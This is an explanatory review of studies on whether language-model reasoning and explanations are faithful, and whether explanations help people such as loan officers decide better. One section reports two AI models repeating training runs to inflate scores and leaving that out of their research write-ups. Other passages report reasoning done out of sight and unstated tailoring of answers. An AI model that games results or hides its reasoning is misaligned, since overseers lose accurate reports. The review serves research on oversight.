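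The standard used to judge the reasoning greatly affects the results, even on the same answers. Young's main method used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the cue. A second procedure first searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to three other models.

| Cue | Disclosure according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosure according to keywords and three models |
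|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Answer the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer from unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Nearly all the reasoning mentions the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 classified only about half of it as relying on the professor's opinion. The rest may mention the professor but support B on other grounds. A reader would know about the cue but could easily underestimate its effect.

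*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the cue. The reasoning it does include can still be true. A loan officer's memo, for example, might give two real reasons for a refusal and leave out a third. The memo would be accurate but incomplete, and the applicant might most want to contest the missing reason.

Replies mention cues much less often than chains of thought do. A rough keyword count by Young found the cue in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but 28.6 percent of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young thinks the models suppress the information, but the prompt asked them to select exactly one answer, so some replies may have been too short to include reasons. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap in 10,506 cases. Only the chain of thought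 acknowledged the cue in 55.4 percent of them, and neither text did in 11.8 percent, so an officer who sees only the reply would miss most of these influences.

Disclosure also depends on how the cue reaches the model. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. Their cues revealed a person's preferences, such as political views, before the model advised on a question like whether a county should resettle refugees. They measured how often the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer to those preferences, which is a stricter test than checking whether it mentioned them.

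Every model stated this decision less often when the cue came from a document retrieved by a software tool than when the same text was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes instead of reading a summary. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. A lender's system would probably retrieve much of an applicant's file with such tools, so these results are more relevant to lending than results from tests that put the cue in the question.

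Cue tests are uninformative when a model ignores the cues. Mayne, Kang and colleagues call this a vanishing signal in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), and note that Anthropic reported having no viable dedicated test of faithfulness for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The problem seems less serious for open-weight models, since the cues in Young's study changed between 20 and 45 percent of each model's answers on average. A model that ignores an obvious cue, such as a professor's opinion, may still respond to less conspicuous details.

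### Unmentioned influences on loan decisions

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for such details in seven models' decisions on loans, hiring and university admissions. Another language model read a few applications, suggested characteristics that might matter and wrote pairs of applications that differed in one of them. Some decisions would change by chance in either direction, so the researchers tested whether changes in one direction significantly outnumbered those in the other. They then checked whether the models' reasoning cited the characteristic.

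On the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than applicants from majority ones, or about 92 more approvals over 2,500 synthetic applications. The model mentioned religion in its reasoning in only 12.4 percent of the cases where religion changed the decision. One pair of applications differed only in a sentence about religion. The model rejected one, citing its debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same ratio.

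Other models responded to how people wrote. Gemma 3 27B's approval rate was 4.4 percentage points higher for applications in a formal tone, but it usually didn't give tone as a reason. In hiring, loans and admissions, the unmentioned effects of gender all favoured women, and those of race and ethnicity all favoured minorities. The directions of these effects may partly reflect alterations to the applications that changed more than intended. A quality check removed 42 percent of the proposed characteristics for this reason.

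This design is closer to a real decision than a test that adds a remark about a professor, and it does not depend on a model following an obvious hint. However, it can find only the influences that someone thinks to test, and it does not show whether an influence is improper. A lender, for example, might have a legitimate reason to consider how clearly an applicant writes.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

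Mayne and colleagues tested explanations by how much they help predict a model's other decisions. In one task, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees this decision and the record of a second, similar patient, and predicts what the first model will decide about the second patient. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. If the explanation gives the real criteria, it should improve the prediction.

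The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 percent, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30 percent of the possible improvement. Mayne and colleagues used five predictors to test 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. The second case in each pair usually came from a real record that differed from the first in at most two features. Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains of 11 to 37 percent. The average gain was 6 percent on moral dilemmas and 43 percent on diabetes.

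Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

Much of the average gain may come from general good sense rather than insight into the particular model. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. In every family, the gain was still about nine-tenths as large, falling from 35.9 to 31.7 percent for the GPT-5 models. They conclude from the remaining difference that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That seems a fair reading, but a user who finds an explanation helpful is mostly learning what any sensible adviser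 would consider.

The predictors were also language models, not people. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with both people and models, and Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive. The evidence is less favourable for open-ended requests, where almost anything could affect the answer, than for structured tasks such as those using heart records, where only a short list of features could. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, and found that explanations from two Qwen models did not help predictors. Training the models to explain themselves helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the new explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

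Even a perfect score on a prediction test would not show that an explanation describes how the model computes its answers. If the explanation is that the model adds numbers by carrying the 1, a reader can use that method to predict every correct answer the model gives, even if the model never carries anything.

### Comparing the stated method with the internal one

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It describes two parallel paths inside the model, one that roughly estimates the total and another that works out the last digit. If the estimate is in the low nineties and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. When someone asks how it got the answer, the model instead describes the method that schools teach, in which 6 plus 9 makes 15 and the 1 carries over. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain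 addition from people's explanations but had to develop its own way of doing it.

The researchers identify internal features that represent concepts, trace how these affect each other and alter some to see how the model's answer changes. For example, the model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers replaced its internal concept of Texas with that of California, the answer became "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step.

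The same tools can sometimes distinguish real calculations from invented ones. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, Claude's internal features represented the square root of 64, which matched its written steps. But when a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes described a calculation that the tools found no sign of inside the model. When the prompt hinted at an answer, it sometimes worked backwards from that answer to produce its steps.

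This comparison tests faithfulness more directly than the other tests do, but it is slow and incomplete. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that people needed hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. Failing to find the stated calculation is therefore weaker evidence against the model's explanation than finding a different one. The method is also too slow for a loan officer to use on each application.

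### When a model needs its written reasoning

The strongest defence of written reasoning is that hard tasks force a model to use it. A model can add 36 and 59 without writing anything, so its explanation can describe a method it didn't use. For a problem with twenty steps, it may need to write down intermediate results and read them back. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* that people should treat a chain of thought as a scratchpad, not as a story about the model's reasoning. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a test that gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed a chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automatic monitor to detect that the model had used it.

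Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether a model uses its stated reasoning by planting errors in it. They altered one step in a correct chain of thought, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. If the final answer stayed correct, the model had either corrected the error openly or carried on as if it were not there. If the answer became wrong, the model had probably used the altered step.

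| Task for Gemma-2-9B | Accuracy before the change | Wrong answers after a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The types of planted error differed between tasks, which could have produced the pattern, so Jia and Mu also compared similar numerical errors across tasks. The share of wrong answers was still about 16 times higher on a hard arithmetic task than on school mathematics. The 40.9 percent figure may be too high, because human annotators judged that the model had ignored the planted step in 40 percent of a sample of cases labelled as following it. The pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B but was weaker in a small DeepSeek model trained for reasoning, which recovered from more of the errors. All three models are far smaller than the leading models, for which the same problems would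 be easier.

Some models can do part of their reasoning without writing it down. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested whether models answer better after "filler tokens", extra text that contains no reasoning. On one task, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8 to 57.0 percent. Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 61.7 to 91.7 percent, although limits on how the researchers could run that model may have affected the result. The filler let the models do more computation that a reader of the text could not follow.

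A chain of thought can also be necessary but incomplete. A model might need to write out a long affordability calculation for a loan and still let the applicant's religion affect how it weighs the result. A short loan file may not need much written reasoning at all. The defence is therefore better for checking whether a model carried out a complicated plan than whether it treated two applicants alike.

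### Models' reports on their own experiments

Extensive work on a task does not guarantee that a model will summarise it accurately either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an October 2026 study in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better method for training language models. Epoch gave each model 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors and compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for speed, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying earlier techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

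Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated almost identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to produce a high score. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method does nothing. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only briefly and only for some measures, while GPT-5.6 Sol left them out. Both write-ups also described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work they built on.

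The transcripts showed that both models had recognised that the repeats would falsely inflate the scores, and Fable 5 described some as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. They also say that the write-ups were not directly untrue, which makes the problem harder to spot. A manager could check every sentence and still overestimate the method, because the write-ups left out the important fact, which could be found only in the record of the runs.

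### Using an argument without trusting its source

A person can check an argument even if it played no part in producing the answer, just as they can check a route drawn through a maze. If the debt-to-income ratio and the missed payment are correct, and the lender's policy treats them as grounds for refusal, a loan officer can adopt them as reasons for the decision. People may still fail to notice a bad argument.

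However, an unfaithful argument gives the officer no basis for predicting the next decision. In the pair of applications that differed only in religion, the model refused one applicant, citing a debt-to-income ratio that an officer could have checked and found correct. The officer might then have expected the model to refuse the other applicant, who had the same ratio, but the model approved that applicant.

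## Experiments with people: feature, example and counterfactual explanations

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still not help the person who reads it. To test whether explanations help, researchers give people a task with a known correct answer, such as telling real hotel reviews from fake ones. They randomly assign each person to one of three groups. The first works alone, the second sees the model's advice, and the third sees the advice with an explanation. The explanation is usually a feature attribution, and sometimes a counterfactual or a few similar past cases. Because assignment is random, if the third group does clearly better than the second, the explanation is the likely cause.

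### Counting right and wrong advice separately

Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, why agreement and accuracy are misleading measures in such experiments. The rate at which people agree with the system does not show whether its advice influenced them, because they might have reached the same answer alone. People who accept everything from an accurate system also score well on accuracy without using any judgement. Researchers therefore also need to count how often people accept wrong advice (over-reliance) and reject right advice (under-reliance).

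A rise in average accuracy can hide over-reliance. In an invented example, a system advises on 100 loan applications and is right about 80 of them. The officers can only approve or refuse each one, so they decide correctly when they reject wrong advice.

| | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Officers accept right advice | 80% | 90% |
| Officers accept wrong advice | 50% | 70% |
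| Right decisions out of 100 | 74 | 78 |

With the explanation, the officers make four more right decisions but catch fewer of the system's mistakes, and they would have scored 80 by always following the system. If the system were right about only 60 applications and the officers behaved the same way, the explanation would lower their score from 68 to 66. The result of such an experiment therefore depends partly on the accuracy of the system the researchers chose.

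In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices. Experienced loan officers might behave differently.

### The average gain from an explanation

The most recent meta-analysis, Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combines 33 studies from 27 articles. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) The meta-analysis reports standardised differences. A standardised difference is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.5 means a gap of 5 points.

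In a comparison with about 4,600 participants, people who received advice with an explanation scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people who received no support. This moderate gain includes the benefit of the advice itself. People who received advice with an explanation scored 0.09 standard deviations higher than people who received the advice alone (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16, about 7,700 participants). If scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the explanation would add about one percentage point.

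Even the 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias by checking, for example, whether the researchers described how they assigned people to groups and whether they removed participants afterwards. In studies with a low risk of bias, explanations added only 0.05, not a statistically significant gain. The gain was 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in the four studies with a high risk. Without those four, the overall gain falls to 0.07, just short of significance.

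An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, covered only nine articles. It estimated the gain over advice alone at 0.07, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. Tripling the number of articles has barely changed the estimate but has made a large average benefit much less likely.

The type of explanation did not clearly matter either. Haag found a gain of 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but the differences were not significant. Haag suggests that how well an explanation suits the task matters more. This is plausible, since a counterfactual seems more useful for advising an applicant than for sorting reviews quickly, but the meta-analysis did not measure suitability.

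It also measured only accuracy, on tasks with right and wrong answers. An explanation would score zero if it let an officer decide equally well in half the time, or if it increased people's acceptance of right and wrong advice by the same amount.

### More agreement, right or wrong

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found roughly this pattern in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* They had noticed that in earlier studies where explanations raised people's accuracy, the system alone usually did better still. In one such experiment, on detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 percent of the time, people given the system's advice with explanations 75 percent, and the system alone 87 percent.

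They therefore chose tasks on which people and the system were about equally good. In two of them, participants judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive, with help from a system that was right about 84 percent of the time. Guo and colleagues later reanalysed these data. The third task used logic questions from a law school admission test. Participants learned after each answer whether it was correct. On the review tasks, they earned an extra bonus for scoring above 90 percent, which they could not do by copying the system.

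On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82 percent. With the system's advice and its stated confidence, they scored 89 percent. When the system also highlighted the words that had most influenced it, they scored 88 percent. On all three tasks, people and the system did better together than either did alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing the advice and confidence figure.

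For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations raised accuracy when the advice was right and lowered it when the advice was wrong. For the book reviews, however, explanations helped people when the advice was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the system's mistakes on books were so obvious that people learned to distrust it. The advice was wrong on only eight of the 50 reviews in each set, so a few unusual reviews could have strongly affected these results.

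As a remedy, the researchers had the system highlight the best evidence for both answers when its confidence was low. People then agreed with low-confidence advice less often, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. One reason may be that even this advice was right on 18 of 25 reviews, so people who doubted it often rejected the right answer.

### When people can see the whole model

Highlighted words show only part of a model's reasoning, so a fully traceable model might help people more. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood. Some used a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others used a model with eight. Half of those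 with a model could see its formula. Everyone with a model saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices.

People who saw the short formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model with its workings hidden. On ordinary apartments, everyone would have done better on average by copying the model.

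The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the predicted price was far too high. People who could see the formula had the information needed to spot the mistake, yet they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not see it. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to those of an ordinary American town, gave the same result.

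Two further experiments investigated the cause. When people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, those who saw the formula were no worse at correcting the mistake. In the final experiment, people who saw the formula were again worse at correcting it, but this difference largely disappeared among those who also saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the numbers in the formula probably distracted people from the apartment itself.

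This result gives little reason to expect a loan officer to catch errors by glancing at a points table. But the researchers had found the flaw by reading the formula, which is how they knew what kind of apartment to invent. A traceable model may therefore be more useful to an auditor with time to study it than to an officer in the middle of a decision. The officer might gain more from a simple warning that a case is unusual, which a lender can also add to an opaque model.

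### The cost of checking

People may also fail to catch errors because checking is not worth the trouble. Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, describes over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh the costs and benefits of doing the task against those of trusting the system. A simplified version of this idea is that people check when

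chance that the advice is wrong × reward for correcting it > effort of checking

Suppose a right answer to a maze pays 50 cents and the system is wrong one time in five. Checking the system's answer is then worth 10 cents on average. A person who would pay 30 cents to avoid solving the maze will accept the answer unchecked. If the system draws a route that takes 5 cents' worth of effort to follow, the person will check it.

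In five experiments, 731 participants worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze, and the results supported the account. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much money was at stake. The fifth experiment measured how people trade effort against money and used this to value different explanations. Mazes are a favourable case because a drawn route lets people verify the answer, which few explanations do. A feature attribution for a loan decision takes effort to read and may still leave the loan officer unsure whether the advice is right.

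The cost-benefit account also implies that people may check a system less as it improves, which makes each remaining error more likely to go unnoticed. If the system in the example were wrong only once in 50 mazes, checking would be worth 1 cent, and even the person with the drawn route would stop checking. In lending, the officer has to do the checking, but much of the harm from a mistake falls on the applicant, so the officer may have good personal reasons to accept advice unchecked.

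Explanations can also make people surer of their answers without making the answers better. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 people solve visual puzzles in three stages. Participants chose an answer alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, either a heatmap of the influential parts of the picture or a written rationale. They could change their answer at each stage.

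| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any advice | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer improved participants' accuracy but didn't raise their confidence, while seeing the explanation raised their confidence without improving their accuracy. Participants saw on screen that the AI had been right about 76 percent of the time, so they had good reason to follow it much more often than they did.

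With only 27 people, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. The explanation also came last, when people had already decided whether to accept the advice and may have been reluctant to change their minds. A second experiment by Cohen and colleagues avoids that problem, because each of its 100 participants saw only one kind of support. People working alone solved 25 percent of the puzzles, while those with AI support solved 54 to 61 percent. Adding a heatmap, a written rationale or a list of probabilities to the AI's answer made no significant difference.

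### Learning from outcomes

Most experiments find that people working with an AI system do worse than the better of the two alone. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found this in 2024 in a meta-analysis of 74 studies, on tasks that ranged from classifying images to writing code. Pairs did better than either member alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Neither explanations nor confidence figures produced a joint gain.

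Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*. They suspected that the experiments had given people little chance to learn when to trust the system. A typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases and no practice, and participants never found out which of their answers were right. Only ten of the 74 studies gave such outcome feedback in any condition.

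Berger and colleagues measured synergy, the standardised difference in performance between the pair and its better member. A negative value means that the pair did worse than that member alone.

| Support | Results combined | Synergy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations without outcome feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with outcome feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

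In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the system is. For example, an officer who sees the attributions and outcomes for a hundred cases might notice that the system is usually wrong when it relies heavily on time in the job, which the officer could not discover from the attributions alone.

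These figures are correlations, because no study in the set varied feedback at random. The studies with feedback may have had easier tasks, better pay or a system closer to people's own ability. The direction of the result stayed the same when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other recorded characteristics one at a time, but this cannot rule out unrecorded differences. The positive estimate is also based on 24 results, and its interval includes zero.

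Even if feedback does produce the gain, the explanations might contribute little to it. Bansal and colleagues gave participants feedback, and the human-AI pairs with explanations outperformed both the person and the AI working alone, but so did the pairs in which the person saw a confidence figure and no explanation. An experiment that randomly assigned both feedback and explanations could show how much each contributes.

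A lender might struggle to provide useful feedback, since defaults come late and refused applications have no repayment outcome. Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or noisy feedback makes learning harder.

Jessica Hullman, who helped to develop the framework of the ideal decision-maker, and other colleagues raise a more basic objection. According to Berger and colleagues, Hullman's team argues that many experiments give participants too little information for even a perfectly rational person to identify the right answer. If nobody tells participants how often the system is right, or how often each answer is correct, accepting wrong advice may be a reasonable guess. In the team's view, such experiments cannot support gloomy conclusions about human bias.

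The objection is a strong argument against calling people irrational, but a weaker argument that explanations would work under better conditions. Participants in the experiments on apartments and beer reviews saw true prices in training or learned the right answer after every review, and the explanations still did not improve their decisions. Some real decision-makers are also as badly informed as the participants in a poorly specified experiment. If a bank gives its officers scores and attributions but no record of how past advice turned out, the results of experiments without feedback may apply to them fairly well.

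### Explanations that people avoid

In most of these experiments, the explanation appears on the screen automatically, but at work people can often choose whether to open it. Chan (2026) studied that choice in *Preference for Explainable AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, participants acted as loan officers for a private lender and decided how to divide a real, interest-free $10,000 loan between two unemployed borrowers. An AI had rated one borrower as low-risk and the other as high-risk. About 80 percent of participants chose to see the ratings, but only about 45 percent chose to see an explanation of them.

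Some participants received a fixed bonus, and others received one that depended on repayment. The second group was more likely to look at the ratings but less likely to look at the explanations. In a version that drew attention to fairness, this group was about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation. The gap almost disappeared when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with arbitrary details, so a general dislike of extra reading cannot account for it. The registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), proposed using whether a borrower's phone number was odd or even as such a detail.

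The explanations could be unwelcome because some revealed that the AI had penalised non-white or female borrowers. People who learned this were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it was expected to earn the most profit. Those who avoided the explanation could follow the recommendation without knowing they were discriminating.

Other participants did not accept this as an excuse. They could pay to reduce the bonuses of people who had accepted a biased recommendation. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, reports that penalties were 51 percent higher for people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender affected the rating. The bonuses were a dollar or less, so it is hard to say how a loan officer with a salary and a sales target would behave. But the officer would face the same conflict of interest and have much more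 to lose.

A second experiment found that people undervalue explanations even when fairness is not at issue. Participants judged a loan that the AI had labelled high-risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. They stated how much they would pay to learn whether this gap was the reason for the label. They then learned for free that the borrower had studied full-time for a professional certificate during those years. This made the explanation more useful, because they could disregard the label if the gap was the reason for it. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6 percent. The amount rose only when Chan guided people through the reasoning, in which case it increased by 23.7 percent.

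In theory, explanations are especially useful to people with private knowledge. Most of Chan's participants apparently did not realise this on their own, so a lender that offers explanations may also have to teach its officers how to use them.

### Keeping the two judgements apart

If people cannot tell right advice from wrong, another option is to withhold the advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examine a method in which a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

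The researchers compared this method with ordinary advice on ten existing datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis, deepfake videos and predictions of rearrest. They paired people who had judged the same case without help, and worked out what each pair and the AI would have decided together. Independent judgement was more accurate on every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall.

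The advantage comes from cases where the person and the AI disagree. People who received advice tended to keep their own answer, whether or not it was right. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the AI's answer 34 percent of the time, while an independent second person chose the AI's answer 71 percent of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 80 percent of the time, while the second person chose it 47 percent of the time. The table applies these rates to 100 invented cases in which the person is right 70 percent of the time and the AI 80 percent.

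| Right at first | Cases | Right after advice | Right after tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Only the person | 14 | 11 | 7 |
| Only the AI | 24 | 8 | 17 |
| Neither | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 80 |

The tie-break loses four cases where only the person was right but gains nine where only the AI was right. In this example it gets 80, the same as the AI alone. The real data were similar in that independent judgement narrowed the gap where people with advice did worse than the AI alone.

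Explanations did not remove the advantage of independent judgement. Across four of the datasets, people saw explanations in 16 conditions. Independent judgement was more accurate in 11 of these, about equally accurate in two and less accurate in three. All three came from the experiment with fake hotel reviews, where people alone did little better than chance, so the second person was a poor judge of who was right. Across the 16 conditions, Berger and colleagues found no clear sign that explanations made people better at telling right advice from wrong.

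The method adds to staff workload, because the second person had to decide 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. An organisation could limit this burden by reserving its most experienced staff for that role. When the AI is wrong, the method also does about 12 percentage points worse than ordinary advice, so it suits an AI that is usually right and whose errors do no exceptional harm. The researchers recombined old decisions, so none of the participants knew that they were breaking a tie. A senior officer who knows that a colleague and the AI disagree might decide differently.

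The method also helps with accountability, which its accuracy figures do not measure. Every final decision matches the independent judgement of at least one person, either the first, who agreed with the AI, or the second, who settled the disagreement. If an applicant or auditor later asks for reasons, that person can give their own reasons for the decision without having to interpret the AI's.

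## Experiments with people: written arguments

A language model can write an explanation as a short argument instead of a chart of attributions, and people tend to like this. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which general users found written accounts more convincing than the raw attributions in 93 percent of cases.

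In most experiments so far, however, written reasons have mainly made people follow the advice more often, whether or not it was right.

### Lay people and physicians diagnosing skin disease

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested written reasons on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, links the study to a problem doctors now face when patients arrive already convinced by a chatbot's wrong diagnosis.

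Every participant saw an AI diagnosis with a confidence level. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw a heatmap of the influential parts of the photograph, and a third saw similar photographs with the same diagnosis. The fourth read reasons written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that can interpret pictures. A separate image classifier had made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V then argued for whatever the classifier had chosen, so its reasons played no part in producing the diagnosis.

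The lay people each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. The table shows how much each kind of support changed the lay people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Support | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
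| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The more a kind of support helped when the AI was right, the more it hurt when the AI was wrong. Written reasons had the best overall result because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. Compared with the bare diagnosis, they added 4.8 points on right diagnoses and cost 6.5 points on wrong ones. If people reacted in the same way to a weaker system, the gains and losses would cancel out at an accuracy p where

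4.8 × p = 6.5 × (1 − p)

This gives a break-even accuracy of p = 0.58. With a less accurate system, people would do better without the written reasons. The overall differences between the four kinds of support were not statistically significant, but written reasons caused statistically significant extra harm when the diagnosis was wrong.

GPT-4V rarely invented signs of disease. More often it cited a real criterion that the photograph met only partly or unclearly. In one case the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the diagnosis by writing that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a warning sign for melanoma, but harmless moles can be asymmetrical too, and a lay reader is unlikely to know how much weight to give it. Lay people followed correct diagnoses more often with written reasons than with heatmaps or similar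 photographs, even when three dermatologists rated the written explanations as poor.

The physicians had a harder task. They saw a photograph and typed up to three possible diseases. Without help, their first answer was right 11.5 percent of the time, and AI support raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The gain was 25.8 points with the diagnosis alone and 17.7 with written reasons. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best without an explanation. That is true of the averages, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

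When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed with any kind of support. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, because a physician can check an explanation against medical knowledge, while a lay person may use it to form an opinion. This is plausible, but the physicians named the right disease in only about one photograph in nine, so their accuracy could not have fallen much anyway.

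To separate expertise from the difficulty of the task, the researchers gave the same photographs to 320 medical students. They classed participants as deferential if they answered correctly only on cases where the AI was right, and found more deferential participants among the students than among the physicians. However, a student who ignored the AI but knew little dermatology could also fit this definition.

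Written reasons did help the physicians judge how reliable their own diagnoses were. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written reasons and 0.08 without AI, and the benefit remained when the AI was wrong. A physician who knows a diagnosis is uncertain can order a test or ask a colleague. Among lay people, written reasons for wrong diagnoses made confidence a worse guide to accuracy.

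Models have improved much since GPT-4V, so these exact figures probably no longer apply. A newer model should make fewer mistakes, but its arguments for its wrong answers may also be more persuasive.

### Screening proposals for a competition

The diagnoses in that study affected no patients. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, tested written reasons in a real competition run by MIT Solve, a programme that supports social ventures. In the experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 proposals should go forward. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, 72 of the evaluators were experts, and the proposals concerned fairer access to health care. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal,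 and some saw the recommendation with written reasons.

Evaluators with AI advice were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. Both groups with advice made better decisions than the evaluators who worked alone, judged against in-depth expert assessments. Evaluators who saw reasons followed the recommendations more often, but their decisions were no better than those of evaluators who saw recommendations without reasons.

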